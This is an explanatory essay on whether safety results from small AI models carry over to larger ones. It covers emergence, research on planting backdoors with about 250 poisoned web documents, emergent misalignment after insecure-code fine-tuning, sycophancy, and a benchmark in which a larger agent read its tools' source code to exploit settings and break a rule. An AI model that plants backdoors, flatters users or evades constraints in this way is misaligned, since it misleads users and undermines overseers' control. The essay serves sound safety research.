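### More Is Different for AI

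Wei and colleagues adapted their definition of emergence from the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt. His series of posts *More Is Different for AI* takes its title from a 1972 essay by the physicist Philip Anderson, who argued that an increase in quantity can produce a different kind of behaviour.

In *Future ML Systems Will Be Qualitatively Different*, Steinhardt describes four qualitative changes in AI. Cheap storage made learning from data practical around 1995, and faster computers did the same for deep neural networks around 2015. In 2020, GPT-3 could perform many tasks after seeing a few examples in its prompt. The fourth change is "grokking", reported in 2021, in which networks trained on small mathematical problems answered every training example correctly after 1,000 steps, but almost no new ones. After a million steps, they answered nearly all the new ones too.

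The gaps between these dates get shorter, so Steinhardt expects trends to break more and more often. Relying only on extrapolation would then be self-defeating, because one of the trends is that trends break. He acknowledges that his list may suffer from selection bias and give too much weight to recent events. The examples also differ in kind. The first two concern which methods were practical for researchers, while grokking happens as a single network of fixed size trains for longer.

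Steinhardt recommends combining experiments with what he calls the Philosophy worldview, which relies more on conceptual arguments. A reader objected that all his evidence for sudden changes came from experiments and engineering, and that he had given no evidence that philosophical reasoning predicts them better. The reader thought he had shown, at most, that such changes are hard to predict. Steinhardt answered that he considered neither approach superior. He thought most researchers relied about 95 per cent on experiment and 5 per cent on philosophy, and he would advise a more even split.

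We can know that some trends will break without knowing which ones, and a conceptual argument can be just as wrong about a larger model as a fitted curve. But the examples give us a reason not to treat the absence of an ability in small models as evidence that larger ones will lack it too.

### Poisoned training documents

The same small experiment can support two different predictions, depending on which quantity researchers assume will stay constant as models grow. A study of data poisoning provides an example. An attacker may be able to get documents into a model's training data by publishing them on the web, and so plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger. Earlier researchers had assumed that the attacker must control some percentage of the data. On that assumption, larger models are harder to poison because they train on more text,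 so the attacker would need to supply more documents.

Souly, Rando and colleagues tested the assumption directly in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). They trained 72 models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough, while 100 were not. The 250 documents made up about 0.0035 per cent of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016 per cent for the largest.

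Someone who had tested only the smallest model could not have known from its results whether to carry over the number of documents or the percentage. The number would have given the right prediction for the largest model. Using the percentage would have led them to predict that it needed about 5,400 documents, more than 20 times too many.

Souly and colleagues suggest, as a partial explanation, that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset the larger amount of clean text. They saw a similar pattern when they poisoned the data used for fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model for a particular purpose. The number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the data, even when the amount of clean data increased a hundredfold.

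The backdoors in the pretraining experiments only made models produce gibberish or switch from English to German, and more complicated behaviour might need more documents. The experiments did not test whether backdoors planted in pretraining survive realistic safety training, and further training on clean text gradually weakened one of them. The largest model was far smaller than many in use today, so applying the figure of 250 documents to a frontier model is an extrapolation.

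### Emergent misalignment

In 2025 Betley and colleagues reported that fine-tuning GPT-4o to write code with security flaws also led it to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, including some about taking over the world. They called this emergent misalignment, using "emergent" to mean an unplanned result of narrow training in a model of any size.

Other researchers soon reproduced the effect in much smaller models, which are cheaper to study. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes 2025 work in which researchers trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or recommendations of extreme sports. All three families became broadly misaligned, and a very small adjustment to a model's parameters could be enough to cause this. So the effect found in a large model also occurred in small ones, at least with these kinds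 of training data.

The evidence about insecure code is different. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o and 12 open models with 4 to 671 billion parameters. They trained one copy of each model on insecure code and another on secure code, to test whether the flaws caused the effect or fine-tuning in general did. The effect appeared in GPT-4o. Among the open models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 (671 billion parameters) and Qwen3-235B showed it in both runs. Three others showed it in one run, and seven never did.

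A developer who had tested only models with 8 billion parameters would have concluded that training on insecure code does not cause misaligned answers. A different dataset could have changed that conclusion. Schreiber and Goldstein cite work in which Qwen3-32B gave no misaligned answers after training on insecure code, but gave them about 42 per cent of the time after training on medical data. A model a quarter of its size gave them at most 9 per cent of the time.

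Across all 13 models, larger ones tended to be more affected (correlation 0.67). An earlier study by Dickson and colleagues, of models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, found the opposite tendency (correlation −0.63), but that result was not statistically significant, and the study had only about an even chance of detecting a real effect. Misalignment was also rare at every size it covered. The two studies are therefore consistent with a size threshold above 32 billion parameters, but 13 models from a few families are too few to locate it.

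Schreiber and Goldstein also tested stopping fine-tuning early as a remedy. In five of the seven affected runs on open models, this avoided the misalignment while keeping at least 90 per cent of what the model had learned about the task. They note that researchers had tested previous remedies on at most two models, none with more than 32 billion parameters. Testing remedies, like risks, across a range of model sizes matters because a remedy that works on mild misalignment may fail when the misalignment is severe.

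### When the direction reverses

The same change can also have opposite effects on small and large models. In an early example, Wei and colleagues found that fine-tuning on tasks phrased as instructions made models with 8 billion parameters or fewer perform worse on new tasks, but made models with about 100 billion perform better. Another team soon saw the benefit in smaller models with a different design, so size was not the only cause.

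One safety risk can fall while another rises as models get larger. In *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026), independent researcher Jeremy Canale cites a comparison of two Qwen models that read pictures. The larger model relied much less on shortcuts in the wording of a question but was more prone to visual sycophancy, a form of telling users what they seem to want to hear. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) compared sycophancy in the smaller Flash and larger Pro versions of two generations of Google's Gemini models.

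| Models compared | Measure (lower is better) | Smaller | Larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7 and 72 billion parameters | Language shortcuts | 27.5% | 4.7% |
| The same | Visual sycophancy | 72.4% | 95.3% |
| Gemini 2.5, Flash and Pro | Sycophancy score | 1.71 | 1.94 |
| Gemini 3.0, Flash and Pro | Sycophancy score | 1.53 | 1.46 |

The larger Gemini model did worse than the smaller one in one generation and slightly better in the next. Google may have changed its training methods between the two generations, but *The Granularity Gap* could not confirm this.

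Larger agents, too, are sometimes safer than smaller ones and sometimes less safe. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) tests agents under pressure to break a rule in order to meet a target. In 12.5 per cent of cases, OpenAI's 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss model behaved safely and the 120-billion-parameter version did not. The larger model read the source code of its tools and found settings it could exploit, whereas the smaller one ran the tools as they were. With Qwen3.6 models, the larger behaved safely and the smaller did not in 16.2 per cent of cases, and the reverse happened in only 1.2 per cent. Greater ability evidently helps a model find ways around a rule as well as recognise why it should obey it.

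Post-training probably accounts for much of this variation. *aiXamine* (2026) compared models that shared a base model but had different post-training, and found that their safety often differed more than that of models from unrelated developers. Comparing two sizes of model from one developer therefore shows the effect of size only if both had the same post-training. *aiXamine* also found signs that a model needs a minimum size to learn complex safety behaviour.

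Occasionally a safety-related trend is consistent along one dimension but not another. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema et al., 2026) studied how much of a model's error is random variation between attempts rather than a consistent mistake. In every task and frontier model measured, the random share was larger when models reasoned longer or took more actions. The effect of model size depended on the experiment.

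### A measured trend or a known mechanism

OpenAI could predict GPT-4's loss from a trend it had measured in models trained by the same methods, without needing to know why the formula worked. The calculation for the 50-step task relies on a mechanism, because the success rates of the steps multiply when errors are independent, whatever the model's size. The poisoning result is supported by both a measured trend and a plausible mechanism, so it is more credible than if it had only one, at least near the sizes tested. Claims that safety improves or worsens with size often have neither. Canale notes that most published comparisons cover only two to five sizes within one model family.

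A trend can fail even when the measurements are good. Canale proposes measuring, for each risk, how much effort it takes to bring a model of size N up to a fixed standard of safety, and fitting this effort to a formula *a*N*ᵏ*. If *k* is below 1, the effort grows more slowly than the model. He proves that if several such terms add up, a fit to small models underestimates how fast the total will eventually grow. Suppose that the effort is really

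99N⁰·⁵ + N¹·⁵,

with N = 1 for the smallest model. The second term is then 1 per cent of the total, and the measurements look like 100N⁰·⁵¹. For a model 10,000 times as large, this fit predicts an effort of about 11,000. The true figure is about 1,010,000, nearly all of it from the term that hardly showed at first.

Canale's own measurements are mixed. Using public data on small text classifiers, he found that the computation needed to keep attacks below a 10 per cent success rate grew with model size N as N⁰·⁶, so a model ten times as large needed about four times as much. In Qwen models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, the effort needed to correct risky stated preferences grew as N⁰·⁴⁸ overall, but more steeply among the largest models. A hidden term would produce this pattern, but a pilot study of one model family can't establish that such a term exists. Canale makes no claim about frontier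 models.

Knowing the mechanism is the best protection against such surprises, and Steinhardt thinks simple systems can reveal mechanisms that hold very widely. He cites biologists who studied bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria, when many colleagues thought these viruses were too simple to teach them much. Their discoveries became a foundation of molecular biology and genetic engineering. He also notes that adversarial examples, inputs altered slightly to fool a network, have affected every kind of neural network he knows of since researchers discovered them in 2013.

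A reader answered that the biologists already knew a great deal about people and were looking for mechanisms that people might share. Aliens who had seen only bacteria might conclude that the intelligent inhabitants of Earth reproduce by dividing in two. Developers are in a better position than these aliens when they plan a model that differs from the last one mainly in size. They become more like the aliens as the next system gains new kinds of training, tools or memory, because the small models may have nothing that corresponds to these additions.
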